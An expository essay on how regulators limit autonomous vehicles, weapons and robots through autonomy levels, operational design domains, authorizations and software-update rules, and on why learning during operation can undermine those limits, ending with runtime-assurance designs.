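The DMV can act only on breaches it knows about, and most of its information comes from the manufacturers. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent.

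The new rules also require staff to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the company to direct its fleet away from a geofenced area within two minutes of a request. San Francisco officials had complained of waiting almost an hour. But the 30-second rule does not cover the cars' own requests for help, which piled up during the power outage.

### Zoox and a permission that can widen

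The federal government has no equivalent permit for driverless cars. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as mirrors and brakes but do not yet cover how well software drives. NHTSA normally gets involved before deployment only when a manufacturer needs an exemption from those standards.

Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, needed an exemption from US safety standards because its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) announced that it had waived parts of eight standards until 31 July 2028, on the basis that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. According to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*, Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years. In July 2026, Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles in its fleet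 because their software might not detect heavy smoke.

Exemptions used to come with one set of terms for a vehicle's whole life, if they had terms at all. That is adequate for a missing mirror. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) argues that it does not work for automated driving, because a small, slow service in one district may later acquire quite different capabilities. The agency therefore now attaches a permanent condition to the exemption, which makes the vehicles subject to *Operational Authorizations* that it can replace. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* sets out the steps:

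1. The manufacturer applies, and the public can comment on the application.
2. If NHTSA grants the exemption, it issues a first authorization based on what the system can do now.
3. The manufacturer may later ask to change the locations, the terms or the vehicle's capabilities.
4. If NHTSA agrees, it issues a modified authorization and publishes it.

The applicant makes the first proposal for the operational design domain. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* lists the domain among the information NHTSA expects, along with how the company will monitor and control its vehicles. NHTSA discusses the conditions with the applicant before granting permission.

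Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* summarises the conditions of Zoox's authorization. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and the vehicles may not operate in adverse weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight. Zoox reports monthly on events such as lane departures and traffic citations. NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorization, and can order every vehicle to stop if it identifies an imminent safety risk. "Adverse weather" is as hard to test as SAE's "fair weather", unless the authorization itself defines it in measurable terms.

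This arrangement seems better than guessing in 2026 what the vehicles will be able to do in 2028. Its weakness is that the formal comment period comes at the start, when the service is smallest. If Zoox later enters another city, residents can read the new authorization once NHTSA has issued it, and anyone may petition the agency to change or end the exemption, but by then the vehicles may be on their streets. California requires a minimum number of test miles for each expansion, whereas NHTSA sets its terms case by case.

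Hunton points out that the federal exemption also doesn't replace state permission. Zoox's vehicles can carry paying passengers only where both NHTSA and the state allow it. If NHTSA allowed a service in San Francisco at all hours and California allowed it only at night, the service could run only at night.

A robotaxi with a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors needs no exemption, so it is not subject to an Operational Authorization, even if its software is worse than Zoox's. NHTSA has authority over Zoox's operation because the vehicle lacks a steering wheel. Morrison, the agency's administrator, expects NHTSA to develop the first federal standards for automated driving by the end of the Trump administration, which could close this gap.

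### Approval before sale: the United Nations and Britain

Many countries require an authority's approval before a manufacturer can sell a new type of vehicle. Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, when one country's authority approves a type, other countries that apply the same regulation recognise the approval. UN Regulation No. 157 follows this system and covers only automated lane keeping.

A broader draft UN regulation on automated driving systems would cover other roads and vehicles without drivers. The manufacturer would define the domain and submit a safety case. The authority would audit how the company manages safety, assess the safety case, and test the vehicle on tracks and public roads. The manufacturer would then have to keep monitoring its vehicles and report safety problems.

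The UN's forum for vehicle regulations scheduled its vote on the draft for June 2026. Governments have six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new regulation, so a regulation adopted in June could not take effect before about January 2027. National traffic law would still determine, for example, whether a passenger may sleep in an approved vehicle.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 regulates the vehicle separately from the company responsible for it. The Secretary of State for Transport can authorise a vehicle only if it passes a *self-driving test*, meaning that it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene. The authorisation specifies the automated features and the locations and circumstances in which they may operate. These limits are effectively an operational design domain, although the Act does not use that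 term.

An *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must ensure that the vehicle continues to pass the test. If the entity fails in its duties, the government can order it to correct the problem, fine it, or vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information can be a crime. The Act's standard for safety principles is a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. This is clearer than "unreasonable risk", but someone still has to decide how to measure it.

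Much of the Act depends on later regulations. In June 2025 the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and moved permits for small passenger pilots forward to spring 2026.

### A level as a legal trigger

California's permit rules apply to vehicles at SAE levels 3 to 5. Below level 3, a manufacturer needs none of the test miles, safety cases or approvals described above, so moving from level 2 to level 3 has far greater legal consequences than moving from level 1 to level 2. Level 4 adds duties, including the emergency phone line and reports of stranded vehicles.

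British law, like the SAE levels, distinguishes features that a person must monitor from those that a person need not, though it doesn't use the SAE numbers. If an unmonitored feature needs someone in the vehicle who can take over, the Act calls that person the *user-in-charge*. While the feature is driving, the user-in-charge is generally not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives, whereas a driver supervising a level 2 feature doesn't have this protection. If the vehicle doesn't need a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must take responsibility for the journey.

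Full Self-Driving in Tesla's private cars is classed as a driver-assistance feature, so the driver must watch the road. California's definition of an autonomous vehicle excludes such features, so Tesla can sell them there without a driverless permit. NHTSA's crash-reporting order still covers level 2 assistance as well as automated driving.

California also regulates how manufacturers describe their cars. If an advertisement would lead a reasonably prudent person to believe that a car is autonomous, the law treats the advertisement as a claim that it is. Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026) links to a report that Tesla avoided a halt to its California sales over its marketing of Autopilot. The advertising rule protects buyers from confusion but does not change Autopilot's level.

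The Business Times' *Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi service* describes a limited paid service in Texas and Florida that uses Model Y cars, some with human backup drivers. Under SAE's rules, a car with a backup driver is a level 4 prototype if the driver is there to test it, but level 2 if the design depends on the driver, even though the driver may do the same thing in both cases.

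SAE's levels rely on the manufacturer's intention, which is a poor basis for deciding when a law applies. California's definition refers to SAE's levels but also to the system's capability, which is a better basis because an inspector can test it. However, a company can still keep a very capable system below the legal threshold by requiring a driver to watch.

Tesla cannot plausibly call the Cybercab driver assistance, because it has no steering wheel or pedals that would let someone on board take over. Hours after Tesla opened rides to the public in Austin on 3 September 2026, NHTSA opened an audit of about 1,000 of the cars. The audit concerns how Tesla determined that they meet federal safety standards and does not assess where they can drive safely.

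If the Cybercab complies with federal safety standards, Tesla can build any number without the kind of authorization that restricts Zoox. If it doesn't, Tesla needs an exemption to deploy it commercially. The exemption would limit Tesla to 2,500 vehicles a year and allow NHTSA to set conditions on their operation. Lars Moravy, Tesla's engineering chief, has said that the limit will not apply to the Cybercab, without explaining why.

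Zoox also certified its own vehicle at first. NHTSA inspected two of the vehicles and, in December 2024, reported multiple apparent failures to comply. In August 2025 the agency gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations, on condition that it remove or cover its claims of compliance. In a letter, NHTSA limited the exemption to named vehicles and prohibited paid rides. Zoox received its commercial exemption a year later. That history suggests that Tesla's position is weak, but it isn't a ruling on the Cybercab, and former NHTSA officials told Reuters that the agency has not always won such disputes in court.

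Even if the equipment complies, the software may not be good enough. Tesla claims its software is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Its Austin service has had no fatal accident, but this is weak evidence of safety because human drivers in the US average roughly one death per 80 million miles. A fleet that had driven 5 million miles would probably have no deaths even if it were several times as dangerous as human drivers. Former employees told Reuters that the software still struggled with basic manoeuvres. Bryant Walker Smith argues that no public information suggests Tesla is close to driving reliably in the wide range of conditions that a car without controls must handle.

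### Limits on an autonomous weapon

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applies similar limits to the use of force. The January 2023 edition replaced the 2012 original. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

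This distinction also affects whether a weapon legally requires review. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some defensive systems that operators supervise, such as those that intercept incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

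The directive also requires the weapon to complete each engagement within a time frame, a geographic area and other relevant constraints that are consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to find and destroy radar vehicles in a 10-by-10-kilometre square for 30 minutes. If it finds no target in that time, it must stop or ask for permission to continue. If the enemy is jamming its radio, it can't ask, so it must stop. Someone also has to decide in advance what a stopped drone does with its explosives.

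The drone's engineers may have designed it to search for three hours over a much larger area. Their domain describes where the drone can work, and the commander chooses where to use it on this mission. A robotaxi permit usually applies the same domain to thousands of trips, but a commander can set a new area and duration for each mission.

The commander's intentions are harder to enforce than limits on time and distance. The drone can check the 30-minute and 10-kilometre limits with a clock and a satellite receiver, but neither can detect that the radar vehicles have parked beside a hospital, where the commander would not have wanted the drone to attack them. The weapon can enforce only the parts of the commander's intentions that someone has turned into conditions it can recognise. The rest depends on the people who test the weapon, authorise its use and operate it.

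### Who should draw the domain

Developers know which conditions make their cameras unreliable and how much distance their vehicles need to stop. An authority that defined a domain without this knowledge might forbid conditions a vehicle handles well and permit ones it handles badly. NHTSA relies on this argument when it tailors authorizations to each manufacturer and the current capabilities of its system. It also argues that writing terms to cover later changes slows the first approval.

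The opposing argument is that a developer who defines the domain also chooses the conditions on which others will judge it. Philip Koopman fears that Tesla could use a "creative interpretation" of the safety standards to declare the Cybercab compliant, then put large numbers on the road while regulators spend years resolving the question. Michael Brooks, director of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, sees no reasonable interpretation under which the car complies. Both are discussing equipment standards rather than domains, but a company that defines its own domain has the same incentive.

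Suppose an autonomous shuttle keeps failing to detect pedestrians in the rain. Its manufacturer removes rain from the shuttle's operational design domain, and the shuttle passes every remaining test. This is a good outcome if the shuttle reliably stops when rain begins. If its rain sensor is poor, the manufacturer has avoided the test but the shuttle will still drive in the rain.

Developers should therefore draft the domain, but they should not be able to exclude the test of whether the vehicle detects the domain's boundary. The authority can also compare the domain with the streets where the vehicle will run. Some conditions, such as emergencies, can arise on any street. California's rules on truck routes go further, because the public has an interest in where heavy vehicles drive, regardless of how well their software works.

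### Software updates after approval

A company can replace a vehicle's decision policy overnight without changing its operational design domain. If the shuttle's manufacturer retrains the program that detects pedestrians, the shuttle still runs on the same streets, at the same speed and in the same weather, but it may now miss cyclists whom the earlier version detected.

| Regime | What needs a new approval | An update within the same domain |
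|---|---|---|
| California | The seven listed changes | No new approval unless the update makes one of those changes |
| Zoox exemption | Changes to the Operational Authorization | Zoox must disclose milestone releases |
| UN approvals | Changes that affect what the authority approved | The manufacturer assesses the update and returns to the authority if necessary |
| Britain | Changes to the authorised features or their permitted conditions | The responsible company must keep the vehicle passing the self-driving test |
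| Directive 3000.09 | Substantial changes to algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures | Developers repeat tests to check that safety features still work |

California's seven triggers mostly concern where, when and how fast a vehicle drives, and the retrained shuttle matches none of them. The DMV can suspend a permit if a manufacturer deploys undisclosed autonomous functions, but better pedestrian detection is not obviously a new function. The DMV can also ask which software version a vehicle was running, but only after an incident.

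A separate UN regulation, No. 156, requires manufacturers to maintain an audited process for managing software updates. The manufacturer is the first to judge whether an update affects the approval. Directive 3000.09 is the most explicit of these texts, because it lists a substantial change to the algorithms as a reason for a new senior review. "Substantial" is still open to interpretation, since retraining can change many decisions without changing the program's structure.

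Old software can also be dangerous. For privately owned vehicles, the California DMV forbids the manufacturer to let the automated system operate on public roads until the vehicle has installed available updates that the manufacturer has validated. This rule can require an owner to install a version that the DMV has never examined.

One remedy would be to repeat the test mileage after every update, unless the authority had approved the planned change in advance. Fifty robotaxis driving 100 miles a day each would cover California's 25,000 miles in five days. Five shuttles driving 50 miles a day each would need 40 days to cover their 10,000. If the shuttles' update repaired a failure to detect smoke, the manufacturer would have to take them out of service for those 40 days or keep carrying passengers on the faulty software.

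## What happens to the limits when a system adapts during a mission

A system that adapts during a mission may change without anyone noticing, whereas a manufacturer updates its shuttles between trips and knows which version each one is running. The system may switch modes, change how it shares control with a person, make a new plan, or learn a new decision policy. In each case, its autonomy level and operational design domain still guarantee something about its behaviour, but they guarantee least when it learns.

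### How ALFUS treats adaptation

NIST typically uses ALFUS levels as *nominal*, or fixed, descriptions. It left open how to treat the *instantaneous* values, which vary during a mission. All three scores can change. For example, a vehicle's wheels may raise dust that hides the road, which makes the environment more complex.

A cap on a system's level only works if it applies to the instantaneous level rather than the average. Suppose the search robot spends 80 minutes of a 100-minute search at level 3 for human independence, with its operator choosing every doorway, and the other 20 minutes at level 9, choosing doorways itself. Its average level is (80 × 3 + 20 × 9) ÷ 100 = 4.2. If a commander had capped the average at 5, the robot would have complied, even though it spent 20 minutes breaking the fire service's rule that an operator must approve every doorway.

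The ALFUS group also left open whether learning is part of autonomy. NIST defines autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, make decisions and act to achieve its assigned goals. Members discussed adding learning to this list but postponed the question to later workshops. The 2008 glossary still has the same seven abilities. Two robots could therefore have identical scores even if one will later choose its actions by a different rule.

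Adaptation counts in a system's favour. In the reference table for mission complexity, level 10 requires the "highest adaptation", levels 7 to 9 high adaptation, and levels 4 to 6 only limited adaptation. One planning metric gives credit for the range of mission changes a system can handle. NIST also discusses scripted operation, in which a machine runs a preloaded sequence of actions without adapting. The draft definition, listed among the glossary's unresolved issues, does not count this as a mode of operation for unmanned systems.

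A scale that gives robots higher scores for adapting to more changes does not limit how they adapt, because it does not rule out unacceptable responses. Suppose two search robots find a corridor blocked. One goes back and takes a corridor that the crew has already checked, while the other squeezes under a cracked beam. If both reach the next room, both have shown that they can adapt. Capping the score would not help much, because the ability to adapt can help a robot escape danger as well as lead it there.

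### Switching modes and sharing control

Some systems are designed to change their autonomy level during a task, which is called *adjustable autonomy*. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) studies robots with two levels. The operator either drives the robot by hand or gives it a destination and lets it drive there. In a *human-initiative* system, only the operator can switch levels. In a *mixed-initiative* system, the robot's software can also switch levels when it measures a drop in performance.

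Chiou and colleagues ran one experiment with a simulated robot and another with a real one, both modelled on disaster response. Operators who could switch autonomy levels navigated better than those with only one mode, such as remote driving. In the simulation, letting the software switch levels as well improved navigation further. It also reduced the operators' workload and helped them with a second task, mentally rotating three-dimensional objects. But with the real robot, the operator and the software came into conflict over control.

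These results are a good argument against fixing a robot at a low level of autonomy. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, briefly trained plant workers in protective suits drove robots by remote control for hours. According to Chiou and colleagues, the robots had autonomous abilities that people did not trust and so did not use.

But a level is supposed to specify who decides, and the conflict over control weakens that. Suppose the operator takes over to keep the search robot out of an unstable room. The software measures slow progress and switches back to autonomous driving, and the robot heads for the room again. Each mode has a clear level, but neither level determines whether the operator's switch or the software's should take precedence. With adjustable autonomy, a level specifies who decides only until the next switch, so an authority also has to specify who may change the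 level and by how much.

Each mode also needs its own domain. The search robot may need clear air to drive itself and a good radio link for remote control. If smoke blinds its cameras while a thick wall blocks the radio, it is outside both domains. A monitor that checks only the current mode will detect the smoke, but the robot will then switch to remote control without a working link.

A system may also hand over control several times in a row. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes the Electric Elves, software that helped a group of researchers at the University of Southern California with their daily activities for more than six months. The software decided many thousands of times whether to act itself or transfer control to a person. It often transferred control more than once over the same matter, for instance when someone did not respond. Users sometimes wanted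 to influence these transfers so that they would get control in particular circumstances.

The last step in such a sequence determines how strong the limit is. Suppose the search robot asks its operator to approve a doorway, asks the commander after 10 seconds without a reply, and then gives the commander 20 seconds to answer. If the robot then stays at the door, a person still has to approve every doorway, but if it goes in, it can enter without approval whenever nobody replies for 30 seconds. A crew that always answers promptly would not see the difference between the two designs.

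These designs correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on the 1978 scale, where the computer acts if a person approves (level 5) or unless a person stops it in time (level 6). ALFUS members proposed splitting the semi-autonomous mode similarly into "by permission" and "by exception", but the glossary lists this as unresolved. Without the split, a robot could switch between the two while its operator's screen still showed "semi-autonomous".

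### What an approval covers

Replanning and learning change the evidence on which the system's approval is based. They are harder to notice than a switch of mode because they can leave both the autonomy level and the operational design domain unchanged.

Testers run one decision policy in a particular mix of conditions. Their results support a claim that this policy, over this distribution of conditions inside the domain, fails no more often than an accepted rate. The *distribution* is how often each condition occurs. For each condition, multiply its share of the total by the policy's failure rate in that condition, then add up the results:

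average failure rate = sum of (share of each condition × failure rate in that condition)

The operational design domain determines which conditions may appear in this sum, but it does not fix their shares or the policy-dependent failure rates. Adaptation can therefore raise the average by changing either the shares or the failure rates, without taking any attribute outside the domain. A monitor that checks only those attributes will not raise an alert.

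Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) argue in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* that domains set operational boundaries but do not account for trade-offs between values such as efficiency and fairness. The paper proposes *value-aligned operational design domains*, which also rank the vehicle's goals and specify when it must hand a decision to someone else. The paper is about which behaviour people find acceptable rather than how often a vehicle fails, but in both cases two very different policies can fit the same domain.

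The town shuttle shows how large the effect can be. Suppose it runs on dry evenings, and count a failure whenever it does not give way to a pedestrian at a crossing. Its approved policy fails on 1 in 100,000 passages at lit crossings and 1 in 10,000 at unlit ones, which is 10 in 100,000. On its approved route, 10% of crossings are unlit, so the average per 100,000 passages is:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 failures

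If the authority accepts up to 2 failures per 100,000 passages, the shuttle passes.

### When the shuttle changes its route

Now suppose that a burst water main closes the main street and the shuttle plans a new route through quieter streets, where 50% of the crossings are unlit. Its decision policy is the same as before. The average becomes:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 failures

That is almost three times the old rate and well above the authority's limit. All five conditions of the shuttle's domain still hold, since the new streets are on its map and the domain permits unlit streets. The shuttle also remains at level 4 because it still needs nobody to take over. The domain limits which conditions the shuttle meets but not how often it meets them, so their frequency can differ from that in the tests.

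How much this matters depends on how long the change lasts. If the shuttle takes the detour for one evening and passes 100 crossings, the expected number of failures rises by 0.0036, or one extra failure in about 280 such evenings. If it makes the detour its regular route and passes 1,000 crossings a day, it will fail about once every 18 days instead of once every 53. An authority could reasonably ignore the first change but should want to know about the second.

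NIST's definition of adapting to conditions limits a system only to acting "within the confines of its capabilities", which may be far greater than anyone has tested or permitted.

Replanning a route can also remove the reason for trusting the vehicle. NIST describes unmanned military vehicles that follow a path a soldier has just driven. On its own, such a vehicle treats tall grass as an obstacle and crosses it slowly, but it can go faster on the soldier's path because the soldier has already shown that the ground is passable. It must keep very close to that path, and it has only a limited ability to avoid obstacles that appear after the soldier has passed.

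Suppose a tree falls across the path and the vehicle plans a way round it through the same kind of grass. If its operational design domain is defined by terrain type, the vehicle is still inside it, and its autonomy level may not change either. But nobody has driven over this ground, so the vehicle no longer has the evidence that justified its speed. It should slow down, although neither its level nor its domain requires it to.

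### When the shuttle learns a new habit

Suppose the shuttle is back on its approved route and now learns from its trips. Passengers dislike needless braking, so it learns to wait half a second longer before braking, to make sure that someone is stepping onto the crossing. At 30 km/h, it travels about 4 metres in that time.

At a lit crossing, where the cameras see a long way, this makes little difference. On a dry, unlit street the cameras detect a pedestrian at 14 metres and the shuttle needs 9 metres to stop. The half-second delay uses up most of the 5-metre margin. Suppose the failure rate at unlit crossings rises from 1 to 5 in 10,000 and the rate at lit crossings stays the same. The average is now:

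0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 failures

The habit does slightly more harm than the new route, although only one crossing in ten is unlit. The two changes together are much worse than either alone:

| Decision policy | Route | Unlit crossings | Failures per 100,000 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Approved | 10% | 1.9 |
| Approved | New | 50% | 5.5 |
| Learned | Approved | 10% | 5.9 |
| Learned | New | 50% | 25.5 |

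In all four rows the shuttle is at level 4 and inside its domain. After it learns the habit, the level still guarantees that no passenger has to take over, and the domain that the street, speed and weather are permitted. Neither guarantees anything about how the shuttle behaves under those conditions. Smooth braking, the measure the shuttle learns from, would even improve.

Counting failures would reveal the change only slowly. The shuttle passes 30,000 crossings in 30 days, so the expected number of failures is about 0.6 under the approved policy and 1.8 under the learned one. If failures occur independently, the chance of exactly one failure in that month is about 32% under the approved policy and 30% under the learned one, so an inspector who saw one failure would learn almost nothing about which policy the shuttle was using.

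Learning can also make a system safer, and a domain monitor will not detect that either. If the shuttle learned to slow down at unlit crossings and halved its failure rate there, the average would fall to 1.4 per 100,000. Allowing the new behaviour might then prevent accidents, but the authority would need evidence beyond the autonomy level and operational design domain to know that.

### Robots that adapted while they were running

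Experiments on real machines show how quickly behaviour can change during operation. Engineers want it to change because a robot that cannot adapt may, for example, fall over when its load changes.

In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a four-legged robot estimates physical properties of its own body and adjusts its gait to match. In one test, the researchers suddenly added a 5-kilogram load while the robot was walking. In another, they cut the range of its front right leg joints to 30% of normal. The estimates settled in about 0.4 seconds and the robot kept walking. Without adaptation, it typically became unstable and fell shortly after the change. Even with adaptation, it occasionally failed in the most extreme settings.

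This kind of adaptation need not change the decision policy. If the program that turns the estimates into movements stays fixed, carrying 5 kilograms is another situation in which the robot applies the same rule. Testers can try the robot with each load in advance, and the results will still apply when it picks up a load during a mission. The researchers also chose a version whose estimates they could read during the trials, so they could check what load the robot had inferred.

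In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026) changed the policy itself. They attached weights to the two left legs of a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, and let it revise its policy on board for 4 minutes. The robot adjusted the policy towards actions that a *critic* rated highly. The critic is a program trained along with the original policy to predict how well an action will turn out. The robot received no measure of how well it was actually walking.

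The researchers then gave the robot five movement commands and ran five 3-second trials of each. They scored how closely the robot matched the commanded speed, with a maximum of 150. The average score rose from 89.8 without adaptation to 98.7 with it. The largest gain, from 98.7 to 113.5, came when the robot walked backwards at half a metre a second.

The gain is real, but the score does not measure how often the robot falls or how close it comes to people. The test is also too short to detect a failure that happens once in 10,000 steps, since five commands with five 3-second trials each amount to only 75 seconds of walking.

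The critic's judgements are also questionable, because its training did not include the weights. Alfarra and colleagues recognise that a critic can be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions, and their method corrects for this. In simulation, the method outperformed a simpler version without the correction, and adapted robots that returned to flat ground walked as well there as they had before adapting.

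The speed of the changes is a problem for anyone who has to approve the policy. In simulation, the robot revised its policy every 128 steps. If the real robot had done the same at the trials' 50 steps a second, it would have gone through about 94 versions in 4 minutes. Someone who had tested the original policy would have direct evidence only about the first version.

The closest real example of the shuttle's new behaviour is a model car. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) trained a driving policy in simulation and moved it to a one-tenth-scale car. The reward rose when the car drove fast and fell when it hit the edge of the track.

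The car also had a *world model*, a learned program that predicts what will happen next. The car compared each prediction for the next 15 steps with what actually happened, and started to relearn when the error was unusually large. Unlike a domain monitor, this method needs no list of conditions and reacts to anything the model predicts badly.

On the real track, the car drove jerkily and crashed. It began to relearn and settled down after about 8 minutes. It then mostly increased its speed for a while, and later took corners more tightly and steered more smoothly. The track did not change during those later stages, so a domain that described the track would have remained just as accurate. The reward combines speed and collisions in one number, so a higher reward doesn't establish that the tighter cornering was safer.

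The world model probably would not have flagged the tighter cornering either, because it learned along with the policy and got better at predicting what the car would do. A gradual change in how the car drives may not produce the large prediction errors that unexpected conditions do.

Next, Domberg and Schildbach put socks on the car's rear wheels to make them slip. The car sometimes spun in corners, and its reward fell by about 20%. Yet the average error in its predicted observations barely rose. The error in predicting how fast the car was turning had a clear peak, but averaging it with the other errors hid most of the effect. The car did relearn, and ended up driving slightly slower.

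If someone removed the socks, the car might have to learn again. Domberg and Schildbach deliberately leave out experience from before a change because it may no longer apply, and they accept that the car may lose old skills. That is sensible if the change is permanent. But if a shuttle relearned how to brake every winter, it might drive differently next summer than it did in last summer's tests.

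Relearning can also fail. In a simulation with ANYmal, another four-legged robot, the researchers cut the speed of three motors in one hind leg to a third. In nine runs the robot tripped repeatedly and sometimes fell before its walking stabilised, which took about 4 minutes on average. In another run its walking never stabilised, and the method eventually stopped.

A system that uses Domberg and Schildbach's kind of learning has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it, and they expect this to rule out the method in many real uses. They suggest that an inspection robot with a faulty joint should learn only enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, while a rover on another planet may have to keep experimenting because nobody can come to help. That is a better rule than learning whenever possible, because it takes into account the consequences of a mistake.

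These experiments show that a machine's policy can change within minutes while its surroundings stay the same. They don't show that learning raises the failure rate, as it did for the invented shuttle, because none of them measured how often rare, serious failures occur before and after adaptation.

### Does a stricter domain solve the problem?

A defender of operational design domains could reply that the shuttle's domain was badly written. An authority should require the shuttle to be safe in every condition the domain permits, rather than accept a good average that hides a bad result at unlit crossings. It would then not matter how often each condition occurred.

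This works well for the change of route. Suppose the authority requires no more than 1 failure in 10,000 passages at every type of crossing, and the approved policy meets this limit at both lit and unlit crossings. An average can't exceed the highest rate in it, so no change of route can raise the shuttle's overall failure rate above 1 in 10,000, even if every crossing on the new route is unlit. An authority that finds this rate too high can set a stricter limit or exclude unlit crossings.

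The answer depends on having tested each condition separately, which takes a lot of driving. To be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need roughly 30,000 passages without a failure in each condition, because a system that failed at exactly that rate would have about a 5% chance of completing them all. The shuttle's earlier list of five attributes with four values each had 1,024 combinations, so testing them all would take about 31 million passages. One shuttle that passed 1,000 crossings a day would need 84 years.

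Testers can reduce this burden with simulation or by grouping similar conditions, but grouping brings back part of the original problem. "Unlit crossing" covers both a quiet lane and a crossing outside a pub where people in dark clothes step into the road. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for unlit crossings is an average over such places. If the new route has more pubs, the rate can rise even though the policy and the category are the same. Requiring safety in every condition therefore protects against a change of route only to the extent that the conditions are specific.

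A stricter domain does not solve the problem of learning. After the shuttle learns to brake later, it fails on 5 in 10,000 passages at unlit crossings, which exceeds the authority's limit of 1 in 10,000. The authority's requirement is right, but its evidence comes from a policy the shuttle no longer uses. The monitor still checks only the street, speed, rain, light and snow, which all remain within their limits.

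The draft of ISO 34503 describes a domain as the conditions in which a system can drive safely. The defender can therefore also reply that unlit crossings stopped being part of the shuttle's domain when it became unsafe there, so it is now driving outside its domain and the principle still holds. This is consistent, but it makes the domain depend on the policy. The domain shrank on the night the shuttle learned its new habit, while the written list that the monitor uses stayed the same, and nobody could update that list without testing the new policy.

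The manufacturer could instead add the approved version of the policy to the domain as a sixth condition. The monitor would then register every learned change as an exit from the domain. The test results would again apply to the system on the road, but only because the shuttle would be forbidden to learn during a trip. A robot that revised its policy every 128 steps, at 50 steps a second, would trigger the first alarm in less than 3 seconds.

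## Constraints that hold while a system changes

Forbidding the shuttle to learn keeps its test results valid, but passengers lose the benefit of anything it might have learned. Engineers can allow some change and still limit the system by overriding dangerous commands, shrinking the domain when a part fails, attaching conditions to the system's plans, or asking an authority to approve a range of changes in advance.

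### A simple controller that can take over

*Runtime assurance* is a design in which a simple verified controller takes over when a complex one is about to break a safety condition. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces from a 2001 paper by Sha to later work on aircraft flight control and spacecraft. ASTM International's standard F3269 covers this kind of design for aircraft.

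*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) divides a Simplex design into five parts. In the shuttle they would be:

- **Plant:** the shuttle itself, as a moving vehicle.
- **Primary controller:** the learned planner, which drives smoothly but which nobody has fully verified.
- **Backup controller:** a short program that continuously works out how to brake to a stop.
- **Safety monitor:** a program that checks whether the shuttle is about to cross a safety boundary.
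- **Decision logic:** a switch that determines whether the planner's command or the backup's reaches the brakes.

Engineers verify the last three parts and can leave the planner unverified. They can even let it learn every night, because the switch can take control of the brakes away from it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as limiting the learned controller's authority, not proving that the controller is safe.

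Suppose the safety condition is that the shuttle must always be able to stop before it reaches anything in its path. The shuttle travels at 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres a second. The monitor and the brakes together take half a second to act, and the shuttle then slows by 3 metres per second every second, which is roughly what it manages on a wet street. It needs:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

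= 8.33 × 0.5 + 8.33² ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 4.2 + 11.6, or about 15.7 metres before rounding

If a pedestrian is standing on a lit crossing, the monitor must therefore act by the time the shuttle is 15.7 metres away, regardless of the planner's output. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the shuttle can travel another 0.8 metres between checks, so the monitor should act at about 16.6 metres. The planner may have learned to wait half a second longer before braking, but this makes no difference here because the backup brakes first.

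On an unlit street the cameras detect a pedestrian at only 14 metres, too late for the shuttle to stop within the assumed distance. The monitor has to hold the shuttle to a speed at which it can stop within the cameras' actual detection distance, even when the street looks empty. For 14 metres that speed is 28 km/h. Engineers could allow 30 km/h on dry streets, where the brakes work better, but then the monitor would also have to detect whether the street is dry.

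### How far the guarantee reaches

The calculation is correct only if its assumptions hold. If the street is icy and the shuttle slows by only 1 metre per second every second, it needs almost 39 metres to stop. A monitor that acts at 15.7 metres will brake as its engineers intended, but the shuttle will still be moving at about 24 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian.

The monitor also fails if it never receives the pedestrian's position. If it uses the same camera software as the planner, both can miss the same pedestrian. *GURU* reports a similar concern in nuclear power plants, where identical copies of a control system share any software fault, and the established defence is to use different designs. In the shuttle, the monitor could have its own radar, which would not need to distinguish a pedestrian from a dustbin because the shuttle should avoid both.

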